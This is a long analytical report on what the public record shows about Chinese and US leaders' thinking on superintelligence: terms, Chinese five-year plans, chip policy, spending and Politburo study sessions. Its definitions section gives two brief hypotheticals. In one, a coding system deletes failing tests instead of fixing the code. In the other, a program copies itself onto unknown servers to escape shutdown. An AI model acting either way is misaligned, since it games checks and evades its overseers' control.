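# Chinese and US leaders on superintelligence: what the public record shows

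## The question, the terms and the kinds of evidence

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. It does not exist yet, and researchers disagree about whether it ever will. If it does, it will probably come from the United States or China, where companies build nearly all of the most capable AI systems, so it matters what the leaders of those two countries think about it. Both leaderships treat AI as a national priority, but that does not show whether they have considered superintelligence, and the public record on that question is easy to misread.

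Xi Jinping, China's president and Communist Party leader, paid a state visit to Washington in September 2026. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House then announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). President Donald Trump had just begun to call all AI "super intelligence", so the American name doesn't by itself show that the two presidents had agreed to talk about superintelligence in particular.

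Specialists in Chinese policy don't agree about Beijing either. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) dismisses the race between the two countries as a misleading story, and contrasts Beijing's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues instead that the party-state now regards human-level general intelligence as attainable and necessary, and pursues it while also spreading ordinary AI through the economy. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presents the dispute as a dialogue between a Believer and a Skeptic. The newsletter sided with the Skeptic. A LessWrong thread of resources on the Chinese Communist Party quotes its verdict that there was no clear evidence that senior policymakers expected human-level AI soon, no central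 project to build it, and far less money at Chinese laboratories than at American ones. Those judgments date from 2025. By July 2026, the consultancy Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) described Xi's tone as moving from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong".

The difficulty with the US record is different, because its leaders use grand terms freely but it is unclear what they mean by them. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* describes the renaming of AI as an effort to repair its public image, at a time when 71 per cent of respondents to one poll wanted stricter guardrails. Yet Trump wrote in the order that the latest systems represent "not merely artificial intelligence, but a new era of Super Intelligence", which could reflect conviction or salesmanship. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*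 adds that he has consistently dismissed fears that the technology could threaten humanity.

### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do, though definitions vary. The Wire China gives a common one, in which AGI is the point at which AI matches or outperforms humans on most cognitive tasks. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, has defined it as a system "with human-level general cognitive abilities", in a talk quoted by Personal Learnings, a mirror of Kyle Chan's newsletter *High Capacity*. The differences matter because a system that drafts contracts and writes software as well as a professional, but cannot carry a project through six months of setbacks, might pass a test of "most" tasks and fail one of "nearly all". The Chinese policy term *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能) can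 mean either AGI or merely general-purpose AI.

Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is more capable than AGI. An AGI could do the work of a competent structural engineer, while a superintelligence could design a bridge that no engineer would have thought of, and perhaps one that no engineer could check. That last possibility makes superintelligence a problem for governments, because they would have to either trust work they could not check or do without it.

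"Super intelligence" in quotation marks, or SI, has been the Trump administration's name for AI in general since September 2026. Trump called for the change on 22 September in his address to the UN General Assembly, saying that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. A week later he signed an order that requires federal agencies to use the new term in their official communications. Section 3 of the order gives the term the existing legal definition of AI, which Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* summarises as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have set. An email spam filter fits that description, so the new term covers it too.

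Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, also reads the order as giving the two terms the same meaning for now. The president's science adviser had until late November to propose a new legal definition that reflects what the newest systems can do, but only Congress can enact one, and the order leaves open whether the proposal will be made public. After the November midterm elections, Trump announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates listed companies, would make the term "super intelligence" mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026) notes that neither the commission nor the White House immediately gave details. The phrase is no longer much use as evidence in American documents, because "Super Intelligence" in a federal paper from October 2026 may well refer to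 ordinary software, such as a program that sorts passport applications, whereas "superintelligence" in one from 2024 probably has its original meaning.

Transformative AI is AI whose effect on society would be at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. A large number of narrow systems, each good at one kind of work, could together meet this definition. Both presidents have used the comparison. Tom's Hardware's *Xi Jinping calls AI ‘epoch-making’ as China’s focus tightens on domestic tech* (2026) reports that Xi called AI an "epoch-making technological transformation" in January 2026 and likened the change to the Industrial Revolution. Trump told reporters that people were calling SI "bigger than the industrial revolution", according to Business Today. Neither remark is evidence of a belief in AGI, let alone superintelligence, because a person could expect effects on that scale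 from software that remains a tool.

Recursive self-improvement happens when AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research even faster. Suppose a laboratory's model finds a more efficient way to train its successor, and the successor, which is better at research, finds the next improvement in half the time. This might not continue for long, because experiments take time and computer chips are scarce. If it did, the step from AGI to superintelligence could take months rather than decades, and a government that had planned to react once AGI appeared would have very little time.

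Loss of control (*shikong*, 失控, in Chinese) means AI systems acting outside human direction in ways people cannot readily stop. For example, a program might copy itself onto servers its operators do not know about before they order it to shut down. Politicians use "human control" much more loosely. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that warns against building superintelligence, collects Chinese leaders' statements in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). In one statement, a warning about "risks beyond human control" comes right before a call to prevent "autonomous machine killing". The second concern is about weapons, and even a drone with fairly limited intelligence is enough to justify it.

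Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. For example, a coding system asked to get rid of the failures in a set of software tests may delete the tests instead of fixing the code as the programmer intended. People usually notice such behavior in today's systems, but much of the worry about superintelligence is that they would notice too late or not at all.

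### What AI systems can do in late 2026

METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can finish half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. METR's table of January 2026 put GPT-4, from 2023, at about three and a half minutes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, updated in May, put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, near the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. In September, Anthropic said in a post on measuring the pace of AI development that its models "lead" 26 per cent of its AI research, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The company used its own models to do the rating. Many forecasters still expect a long wait. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026)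 expects AGI in 2050, using a demanding definition and assuming it comes this century.

### Four tests of engagement

A leader may use the word "superintelligence" and mean only better software. Four tests help show how far a leader's thinking goes. The first is mention, where the leader names the idea. The second is understanding, where the leader distinguishes superintelligence from ordinary AI. The third is expectation, where the leader says how likely or how near superintelligence is. The fourth is action, which requires a policy that would make little sense unless somebody took superintelligence seriously.

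Suppose a minister tells an industry congress, "Superintelligence will drive our next stage of growth, and our country will lead the world in it." She passes the test of mention because she names the idea. But the sentence would work just as well with "AI" or "broadband" in place of "superintelligence", which suggests that she attaches no special meaning to the word. She gives no date and no odds. If her ministry then subsidises factory robots, it is doing what it would have done anyway. She has passed one test and failed three, yet the next morning's headline is that the government is pursuing superintelligence.

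The tests do not have to be passed in order. A leader who calls superintelligence a fantasy, at least a century off, passes the test of expectation and has engaged with the idea more than the minister did. A leader could also act without ever using the word, for instance through a secret programme. Outsiders would then wrongly record a failure on every test.

Action is the hardest test to apply, because most AI policies also have an ordinary motive. Chip subsidies and export controls make sense to anyone who thinks AI is valuable to an economy or an army. An emergency line between capitals would be useful in a cyberattack by today's software, and Berkowitz notes that it is unclear what kind of incident would justify using the line the two governments agreed on in September. A policy would pass the test more clearly if few governments would adopt it when they expected only better chatbots.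 Examples are a legal limit on the computing power anyone may use to train a single system, enforced by inspectors, and a plan for the week in which a laboratory reports that its models now improve themselves without help.

### Whose views count

In China, the people who matter most sit in the Politburo, a group of about two dozen top Communist Party leaders headed by Xi. The State Council, the government's cabinet, ranks below it and is led by Premier Li Qiang. The ministries that write and carry out AI policy rank below the State Council. Scientific advisers can't make policy decisions, but some brief the leadership directly.

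On the American side the president comes first, followed by the officials he assigns to the subject. Since October 2026 these have included Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Trump put him in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Congress writes the laws and can contradict the president in public, which no Chinese legislature does to Xi. Advisers in universities, research institutes and companies have influence when someone in government listens.

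Company heads are hard to classify. Li Qiang invited Yan Junjie, the founder of the Chinese AI company MiniMax, to a meeting in early 2026, according to Personal Learnings, and Trump hosted nearly two dozen Silicon Valley leaders for lunch on the day he signed his order. Such meetings show what a leader may have heard, but not how much of it he believed.

### How much each kind of evidence weighs

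A leader's own words are the strongest evidence because they don't depend on someone else's account. Xi seldom speaks about AI and uses prepared texts, so a single new phrase can signal a decision. Trump speaks and posts about it constantly, often off the cuff, so a single phrase may mean very little, and what he repeats over months is a better guide. Neither man is a reliable source on what the other thinks. After the September summit, Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the name super intelligence, but Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes the Chinese foreign ministry as saying only that it "respects the US side's wording".

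The next kind of evidence is the readout, the official summary of a closed meeting. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026), on the two presidents' tea at the White House, is typical. It paraphrases nearly everything, including Trump's remarks, in the news agency's own measured style. Readouts are often the best available evidence of Xi's views on AI. ChinaTalk, in a passage that *Xi Jinping’s readout after an AI “study session”* reproduces, counted the readout of a 2025 Politburo study session among "precious few utterances" of his on the subject. A readout is good evidence of what a leadership wants its audience to hear. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, in DigiChina's *Forum* on the 2025 session, describes such sessions as occasions for Xi to signal his preferences to industry and the bureaucracy. The text is therefore partly an instruction to subordinates,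 and it need not include his view of how likely superintelligence is.

Plans and laws rank third. They are better evidence than speeches of whether leaders are acting, because they commit money and officials, but much weaker evidence of what leaders expect. Many people draft them, and a phrase about general intelligence may be there because one ministry wanted it and no other objected.

An official's interview can be franker than any of these, but the official may be speaking only for himself or repeating the president. MeriTalk reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, used the new name at the UN Security Council one day after Trump had called for it. This is stronger evidence that Kratsios was following the president's wording than that he held a considered view about machine intelligence.

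The views of advisers and company heads come fifth, however well informed the speaker. The weak point in the Jamestown Foundation argument is that it uses Wu's claim that AGI is a certainty and ASI the ultimate goal as evidence of what the party-state believes. Wu runs a company that sells AI and does not speak for the Politburo. His claim shows that a prominent Chinese executive can say such things in public without trouble. Advisers who share a platform with officials may also hold back. DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) on that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai describes both advisers and officials as using careful language on stage.

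Press reports from unnamed sources rank last as evidence because the source usually has a reason to talk that readers cannot judge. These reports also reveal more about Washington than Beijing. Reporters in Washington can find several people willing to describe a meeting with the president, while almost nobody who attends the Politburo talks to the press. A lack of leaks from Beijing therefore does not show that its leaders have not discussed superintelligence.

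## General artificial intelligence in Chinese plans and spending, 2017 to 2026

The Politburo deliberates in private, but the Chinese government publishes its plans, and some of them have used the term *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能) since 2017. Whether those plans concern AGI depends largely on how the term is translated. *Rengong zhineng* means artificial intelligence, and *tongyong* means general, common or universal. A Chinese engineer could use the whole phrase for a machine as versatile as a human mind, or for a chatbot that can both summarise reports and write software.

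Professional translators haven't settled on an English equivalent for the Chinese term. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published an English translation of *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, an essay by the AI researcher Song-Chun Zhu. In a note, the translator accepts both "artificial general intelligence" and "general purpose artificial intelligence", but prefers "general purpose" because of how Chinese writers usually use the term. Yet Zhu founded a state-backed laboratory whose English name is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and *Does China care about AGI?* (Chan, 2026) describes it as explicitly dedicated to achieving AGI. Chinese company founders who want to be clear often use the English letters "AGI". The officials who drafted the passages below used the Chinese term.

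### From the 2017 plan to the AI+ opinions

In July 2017 the State Council issued its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China the world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The plan mentions general artificial intelligence in a box listing eight fields of basic theory for researchers to work on. One item is "数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论", which Chan translates as "data-driven AGI mathematical models and theories". DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) gives "data-driven common AI data models and theories", with "common" for "general" and "data" for "mathematical". People who read only that version would have no reason to think of AGI here.

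Another passage of the 2017 plan is bolder, although it doesn't use the term. Its aim for researchers is a "blended and enhanced" intelligence whose learning and reflection "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". However, this intelligence combines people and machines, and the box describes it as research in which "the human is in the loop". A radiologist who works with good software may outperform both the software and every unaided radiologist, even if the software is not superintelligent.

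The Politburo took up the term "general artificial intelligence" in April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It did so at a quarterly meeting on the economy, which Chan at one point mistakenly calls a study session. In ChinaTalk's translation, the leaders wanted an "innovation ecosystem" for the "development of artificial general intelligence". ChinaTalk notes that China's top leaders had not used the term before.

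A couple of months later *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, ran an article titled 重视通用人工智能发展, or "Focusing on General AI Development". Party media often explain big announcements this way, so both Chan and ChinaTalk treat the article as a guide to what the Politburo meant. The article contrasts general AI with specialised AI, which uses a particular set of algorithms and can do only particular tasks. The Skeptic in ChinaTalk's dialogue concludes that the Politburo was talking about software that can do many things, not machines that could outthink people.

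The article supports that conclusion less well than the Skeptic suggests. In the passage that Chan reproduces, the author writes that general AI is "also known as strong AI" (又称强人工智能) and can draw inferences "in a human-like way". Strong AI is an old name for a machine with a mind like ours, and few people would apply it to a versatile office program. But the author gives a modest example, a system that takes in text, images and speech and solves new tasks by recalling related experience. The best chatbots of 2023 already did some of this. Because the definition is close to AGI but the example is close to a product already on sale, a reader in a provincial planning office could have understood the term either way.

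The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology seems to have had the modest version of *tongyong rengong zhineng* (general artificial intelligence) in mind. ChinaTalk reports that the ministry made it a focus of a funding round, alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. The projects were to set up data centres by 2025 with 1,024 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train AI models, whereas American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

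Beijing's city government issued its own measures, with "general artificial intelligence" in their title, on 23 May 2023. They include "探索通用人工智能新路径", or "exploring new paths toward AGI", through embodied and brain-inspired systems, according to the Jamestown Foundation, which calls them the first systematic local policy to treat AGI as achievable. Chan thinks they hardly differ from discussions of ordinary AI. Most of the text supports Chan's view, because it covers shared computing power, open training data, and uses in medicine, finance and self-driving cars. But the officials listed the search for new paths separately from their support for large models, which suggests they thought general AI might need something the models of 2023 lacked.

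In August 2025 the State Council published opinions on "AI+", its initiative to put AI into every part of the economy. The opinions set goals for 2027, 2030 and 2035 and use grand phrases such as a "revolutionary leap in productive forces" and, in social governance, "human–machine symbiosis". The Jamestown Foundation concludes that the State Council has in effect made applied AGI a national benchmark. But none of the nine Chinese phrases it quotes from the opinions contains *tongyong rengong zhineng* ("general artificial intelligence"). Chan writes that the initiative makes no direct reference to AGI.

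### The 15th Five-Year Plan

China's five-year plans rank above most of its other policy documents, and ministries and provinces write their own plans to fit them. The National People's Congress, China's legislature, passed the 15th five-year plan, for 2026 to 2030, on 12 March 2026, and it came out the next day, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, writing in a DigiChina forum on the plan, counts 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the 2021 plan.

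The National People's Congress' *China 15th Five Year Plan* (2026) devotes half a sentence to general artificial intelligence (*tongyong rengong zhineng*), in chapter 12, which covers computing power, algorithms and data. The plan first encourages work on multimodal models, agents, embodied intelligence and swarm intelligence, then adds "探索通用人工智能发展路径" ("explore development paths for general artificial intelligence"). The next sentence begins "推动通用大模型和行业专用模型同步发展" ("promote the parallel development of general-purpose large models and industry-specific models").

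The two sentences bear on the translation dispute because they treat general-purpose large models (*tongyong da moxing*) and *tongyong rengong zhineng* differently. Chinese companies already sell the models, and the planners want companies to put them to work in valuable settings. The planners would hardly need to explore a path to something they were already rolling out, so in this plan *tongyong rengong zhineng* most likely means a system more general than today's language models, one that nobody has built yet. It needn't be as capable as a person, let alone superintelligent.

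Johanna Costigan, who edited the DigiChina forum with Graham Webster, reads the phrase as "general-purpose" AI, meaning a tool people can use for many purposes. She also infers from the word "pathways" that officials regard it as a longer-term goal. These points are hard to reconcile, since AI with many uses was already on sale in 2026. The Chinese text better supports her inference from "pathways".

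A box on frontier research comes at least as close to AGI as this sentence, which Costigan calls the closest that the plan gets. Under brain science, the planners want scientists to "build brain-inspired general intelligence systems" (构建类脑通用智能系统). "Build" is a firmer verb than "explore". The box's separate entry on AI covers chips, basic software, model architectures, interpretable algorithms and safety technology, but not general intelligence.

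The word "explore" (探索) doesn't commit anyone to much. The plan also uses it for spring and autumn holidays for schoolchildren. When the planners want a result they can check, they often give a number, such as 500,000 base stations for an upgraded form of 5G or about 110 gigawatts of nuclear power in operation, but they give no number or date for general AI. Costigan adds that the government's annual work report for 2026, which sets priorities for a single year, didn't mention AGI.

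Press coverage made the plan sound more urgent than this. According to MIT FutureTech's article, China pledged "extraordinary measures" to lead the world in AI, quantum technology and other fields. In the plan's chapter on core technologies, the Chinese phrase (超常规措施) applies to integrated circuits, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. Chips and software matter greatly to AI, but the list doesn't include AI or AGI.

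Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the five-year plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI, though the 2017 plan contains the same Chinese term. As a commenter noted in the LessWrong thread *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan*, the goals of a five-year plan usually feed into the criteria for promoting provincial leaders, so the new mention may attract money in a way that the 2017 one did not. Another commenter thought that half a sentence on AGI in 140 pages suggested that the plan's drafters didn't really understand what AGI would mean.

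### Three readings of the wording

The Jamestown Foundation's October 2025 article argues that AGI is central to Party strategy. It traces this strategy from the 2017 plan through Xi's 2018 speech to the Politburo and local programmes from 2020 onwards to the AI+ opinions. According to the article, Chinese planners see frontier research and the spread of AI through the economy as parts of one policy, because deployment brings in money and political support while research opens the way to general intelligence. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* makes a related argument about one city, that exposing AI to real-world problems there supports China's progress towards general AI.

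Much of the Jamestown evidence depends on reading AGI into words that have an ordinary meaning. The article emphasises the 2017 plan's aim of AI with "strong generalization capabilities". In machine learning, generalisation usually means that a system can handle examples that were not in its training data. A program that finds tumours in scans has to do this with every new patient, but it is still only a program for reading scans. The article treats an industry ministry meeting of June 2025 as another step towards AGI, but the words it quotes are about general and industry-specific large models. It says that Xi's 2018 speech "presupposed AGI ambitions even if the term itself was not used". It also contradicts itself about the 2017 plan, quoting the term from it but later stating that policy in 2017 and 2018 did not use the term.

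The larger problem is that almost any Chinese AI policy would confirm the theory. If deploying ordinary AI in factories counts as a step towards AGI, even a plan that dealt only with factories would support the theory. The Jamestown article was right, though, that AGI was moving from an implicit aim to an explicit one. The term appeared in a five-year plan five months later.

ChinaTalk's Skeptic and Chan argue instead that Beijing treats AI as a general-purpose technology and isn't racing to AGI. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity or the internet, is useful in nearly every industry and takes decades to spread. Chan compares AI+ with the "Internet+" initiative of 2015, and says nobody "won" the internet. The Skeptic points to rules that slow companies down. Baidu had a demonstration version of its ERNIE chatbot in March 2023, but had to wait months for the regulator to finish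 its rules and license the product before releasing it to the public. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who leads the Party's science and technology commission, has said China won't "engage in unrestrained international competition". The Believer dismisses that as diplomacy meant to avoid alarming Washington.

This reading fits most of what Beijing has published. *From "Digital Foundations" to "AI Everywhere"* (Kong and Li, 2026) finds that the Recommendations, the document that preceded the five-year plan, define AI as a general-purpose technology. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* likewise finds that the plan focuses on getting AI into use. The plan's AI+ projects include crop breeding, power grids, AI tutors and help with diagnosis in small clinics.

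ChinaTalk's dialogue and Chan's article both came out before the final plan. Chan wrote in February 2026 that the few official texts with the term seemed to mean general-purpose AI. The March plan is a counterexample, because it covers general-purpose models in a separate sentence. ChinaTalk's conclusion is also narrow. Its test was whether Chinese leaders expect AI that surpasses people in essentially all relevant kinds of thinking, and expect it "within years rather than decades", so a leader who was certain of superintelligence by 2050 would fail. The Skeptic has a good case that Beijing isn't in a hurry, but a weaker case for its lack of interest.

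On a third reading, Beijing is curious about AGI but not convinced. Costigan comes close to this when she writes that officials have accepted AGI as a worthwhile pursuit for researchers "without staking the future" on its arrival. She thinks ignoring the idea would be almost as extreme as insisting that AGI is about to arrive. The plan treats nuclear fusion similarly. The planners want experiments with burning plasma, but their list of power projects relies on dams, wind, solar panels and conventional reactors.

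The curiosity reading fits the wording of the 2026 plan best. It explains why the plan mentions general AI separately, uses the verb "explore" and sets no target. The Jamestown reading does not easily explain the missing target, and Chan's does not easily explain the separate mention. Curiosity also assumes the least of the three, since a government can be curious without committing much. On the four tests, Chinese planners have mentioned general AI and, in 2026, distinguished it from the models already in use. They have published no view on when it will come. Action is harder to judge from a plan, and Chan proposes looking at what the government does.

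### Chips, computing power and open models

Chan says that if Beijing were sprinting towards AGI, it would probably import as many advanced American chips as it could, pool the country's computing power under central control, and stop companies from giving away their best models. This is partly his answer to people who suspect a secret programme like the Manhattan Project. Even if a government never mentioned the goal in its speeches, it would struggle to hide the purchase of several hundred thousand chips.

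Washington had decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. Chan reported in February 2026 that Beijing was allowing in some foreign AI chips while protecting its own chip industry. A month later, the five-year plan called for hardware and software that China controls itself. Charles Sun of Yale, in the DigiChina forum, describes how the state encourages the use of Chinese technology. The Ministry of Finance has proposed a 20 per cent price advantage for domestic products when government buyers compare bids, and energy subsidies have reportedly cut electricity costs by up to half for some data centres that use Chinese processors. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), on the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July, described the shortage of computing power as a real constraint on Chinese companies, although they had found ways to work around it.

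Computing power has become somewhat more centralised because China is building a national network that will send computing jobs to data centres with spare capacity. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, also in the DigiChina forum, explains that local governments had raced to build data centres to meet official targets, often without checking whether anyone needed them. She cites an estimate that about 28 per cent of Chinese organisations use cloud services, against roughly 60 per cent in the United States, which leaves many small installations competing for the same scarce chips. Liu Liehong, the head of China's National Data Administration, has described the network as a long-term project. The network would be of limited help in training a single enormous model, because the chips in a training run have to exchange results constantly and work best close together.

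An AGI project of the American kind would need a giant cluster on one site or a few. The five-year plan raises this possibility in the phrase "论证建设超大规模智算集群", which Paul Triolo of the Asia Society takes to mean that the government will explore building ultra-large clusters. *Lunzheng* (论证) means to study whether a project makes sense, and the planners use it elsewhere for a defence against asteroids and a research station on the Moon. Chan saw no sign in February that the state was taking over data centres from companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, and the plan encourages market-based construction and operation. This indicator will change greatly if officials approve such a cluster and reserve it for one or two developers.

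The position on open models has shifted the most. A company releases an open model by publishing its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so that anyone can download and run it. A government that thought AGI would give it a decisive advantage over its rivals would presumably not let them download its country's latest models. In February Chan found that Beijing was promoting open models heavily, and the March plan calls for open-source technology and communities that are open to the world. Chorzempa noted, however, that nothing in the plan prevents a company such as Alibaba from keeping its models closed.

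By July 2026, Beijing was reportedly considering export restrictions on advanced Chinese models. Asia Society discusses these reports alongside statements by the heads of Chinese laboratories, who said in Shanghai that the government had not pressured them to close their models. Xi praised open source at the same conference. Export restrictions would in practice limit open release, because a company can't keep a model's weights inside China if it publishes them for free download. But such restrictions wouldn't prove that Beijing had begun to expect AGI. Officials might want to deny foreign hackers a useful tool, protect a valuable industry, or have something to trade for American chips.

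All three indicators also rest on the assumption that a race to AGI would look like the American one, in which companies train ever larger models on ever more chips. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes Chinese developers with a different theory of intelligence, which puts more weight on machines that learn by acting in the physical world. The five-year plan lists embodied intelligence just before general AI. If its drafters expected AGI to come through robots and factories, they could pursue it seriously without a 100,000-chip cluster, and Chan's indicators would not detect the effort.

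### Spending, and whether chip shortages explain it

Nobody publishes a figure for Chinese state spending on AGI. The available figures cover AI or chips in general, and they mix government money with loans and company budgets. A ChinaTalk dialogue from early 2025 compares several of these figures with American ones.

| Chinese commitment | Total | Average per year | American comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
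| Bank of China support for the AI industry, January 2025 | 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) over five years | $28 billion | Stargate data-centre project, intended to spend $100 billion a year |
| Alibaba's cloud and AI hardware, early 2025 | 380 billion yuan ($52.4 billion) over three years | $17.5 billion | Investment in 2024: Amazon $77.8 billion, Microsoft $75.6 billion, Google $52.6 billion |
| Alibaba's investment in the developer Moonshot AI | $1 billion | – | Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, $14 billion |

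The Bank of China figure is the closest to state spending, since the state owns the bank, but it includes loans, bonds, insurance and leasing as well as investment, so companies will have to pay much of the money back. It also covers robots, drones, biomanufacturing and new materials. The bank's chairman named computing centres in China's eight designated hubs as a priority, which the Believer takes as a sign that a good share will go to large-scale computing. The Skeptic doubts that cautious state bankers would fund anything as speculative as AGI.

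Direct government programmes look smaller or have other purposes. An earlier AI "megaproject" spent about $300 million, spread across dozens of small research projects. The third round of the state's semiconductor fund, known as the Big Fund, is much larger at $47 billion, but China would want its own chips for cars, phones and missiles even if AGI were impossible. Triolo reports that Chinese banks were increasing their lending to technology companies in March 2026, with some targeting growth of around 30 per cent, and that loans to small and medium-sized firms across the whole technology sector had reached 3.63 trillion yuan by the end of 2025.

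The American comparisons in the table date from 2024 and early 2025, but the gap hadn't closed by mid-2026. Fortune (2026) reported in June that American companies were paying for massive data centres and costly research on the way to AGI, while Chinese companies had less capital, less access to high-end computing power and smaller profits at home. The Chinese companies responded with cheaper models, open source and quick applications.

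ChinaTalk's Believer responds to all of these comparisons by arguing that Chinese companies would build clusters of 100,000 chips if American export controls didn't keep them from getting the best chips. If that is right, low spending is weak evidence of what anyone in China believes.

The Skeptic answers that China added over 1 million AI chips in 2024, by one estimate, which would be enough for several such clusters. Those chips went into small, scattered installations, many of which are partly idle. The Skeptic argues that China lacks someone who believes in AGI enough to gather them in one place. This is a reasonable point, but a count of chips doesn't show how good they are, and they belong to many competing owners. Schaefer's account of local officials chasing targets also explains why the chips are scattered, without reference to anyone's views on AGI.

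The shortage of computing power also complicates the evidence from open models. Sun argues that when computing power is scarce, a company can sensibly give its model away and compete on efficiency. DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose open model R1 drew worldwide attention in early 2025, could therefore aim for AGI and still publish its weights for commercial reasons. The government could approve without having decided anything about AGI.

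A chip shortage explains the H200 case least well, because Beijing hesitated over chips that Washington was willing to sell. Officials who expected AGI within two or three years would have had a strong reason to take all of them, since a Chinese chip industry that caught up in 2032 would be too late. They had good reason to protect Chinese chipmakers, even if that slowed progress now, if they expected AI to matter for decades and didn't trust Washington to keep selling. They could have held that view whether they thought AGI was impossible or just some way off.

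## The Politburo's April 2025 study session and what outsiders cannot see

The Politburo's study sessions have given the public its closest view of China's leaders themselves, rather than their planners, considering AI. At these sessions, an expert lectures on one subject and Xi Jinping gives closing remarks. The Politburo held a session on AI on 25 April 2025. Its only earlier one on the subject was in October 2018, when the computer scientist Gao Wen lectured. The authorities released nothing about the content of the 2025 session except an eight-paragraph readout from Xinhua, the state news agency.

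### How a study session works

Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, started the sessions in December 2002. Until then, scholars who wanted to know what concerned the leadership had to rely on dubious articles in Hong Kong newspapers, according to *The Chinese Politburo Hits the Books* (Saunders, 2007).

*The CCP's Shifting Priorities* (Hart, 2021) describes two ways a topic can reach the Politburo. A member may propose one from his own policy area, or the Party's General Office, a commission or a policy institute may submit one. Hart thinks Xi probably gives the final approval. Xi also chairs many of the commissions that submit topics, so he can influence the proposals as well.

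Preparing a study session takes months. Tanaka (2007), in *党中央政治局集団学習会の内幕*, summarises a Chinese magazine's interviews with participants. The General Office runs the process, the Central Policy Research Office picks the subject, and the ministries concerned find a lecturer and a team to write the lecture. Sometimes several teams compete, and the lecturer doesn't always write the text. The two Party offices then check the final version. Zhengzhou Evening News (2010) recounts that one lecturer, Zhao Shukai, received an unexpected telephone call in the summer of 2006 and spoke on 30 November. These accounts date from Hu's years, but ChinaTalk describes much the same routine under Xi, with as many as three dress rehearsals.

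If the organisers needed about three months in 2025 too, they began in January, just as DeepSeek's new models were drawing attention. ChinaTalk considers DeepSeek the obvious reason for the session. With such long preparation, a lecturer could hardly have included a passage on superintelligence without the approval of Party officials, so if there was such a passage, somebody senior had decided that the Politburo should hear it.

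*The Chinese Communist Party Politburo Collective Study Sessions* (Gore, 2020) describes a typical two-hour session. The members sit by rank around an oval table in Huairen Hall, inside the leadership compound in Beijing, with the general secretary at one end and the lecturer at the other. The lecture takes about 80 minutes, questions and discussion take 30, and the general secretary's conclusions take 10. With about 25 members, the discussion period allows each little more than a minute if everyone speaks.

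Gore believes that under Xi the sessions have become more about policy signalling, or a "political charade", than about learning. Lu, in *The Collective Study Sessions of the Politburo*, likewise considers them far more valuable as symbols than for making policy. But the discussions have sometimes had consequences. Zhang Li, an education official who lectured in 2006, remembered a heated exchange about rural schools, and the government afterwards raised subsidies for poor rural students. Hu questioned another lecturer about financial security and later continued the conversation with him alone. Gore takes both stories from the lecturers' recollections, since Xinhua does not report the discussions.

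### What Zheng Nanning presented

Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University and its former president, gave the April 2025 lecture. The readout states that he explained the subject and made recommendations, but it does not describe them. ChinaTalk notes that the Politburo doesn't share the slides either.

Chinese leaders make some AI lectures public. In April 2024 the computer scientist Sun Ninghui lectured to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which handles legislation between the Congress's full sessions. *Chinese Leadership’s In-House Lecture Offers Valuable Insights into China’s AI Strategy* (2024), in The Diplomat, reports that he advised using AI to develop the real economy and overcome American technology restrictions.

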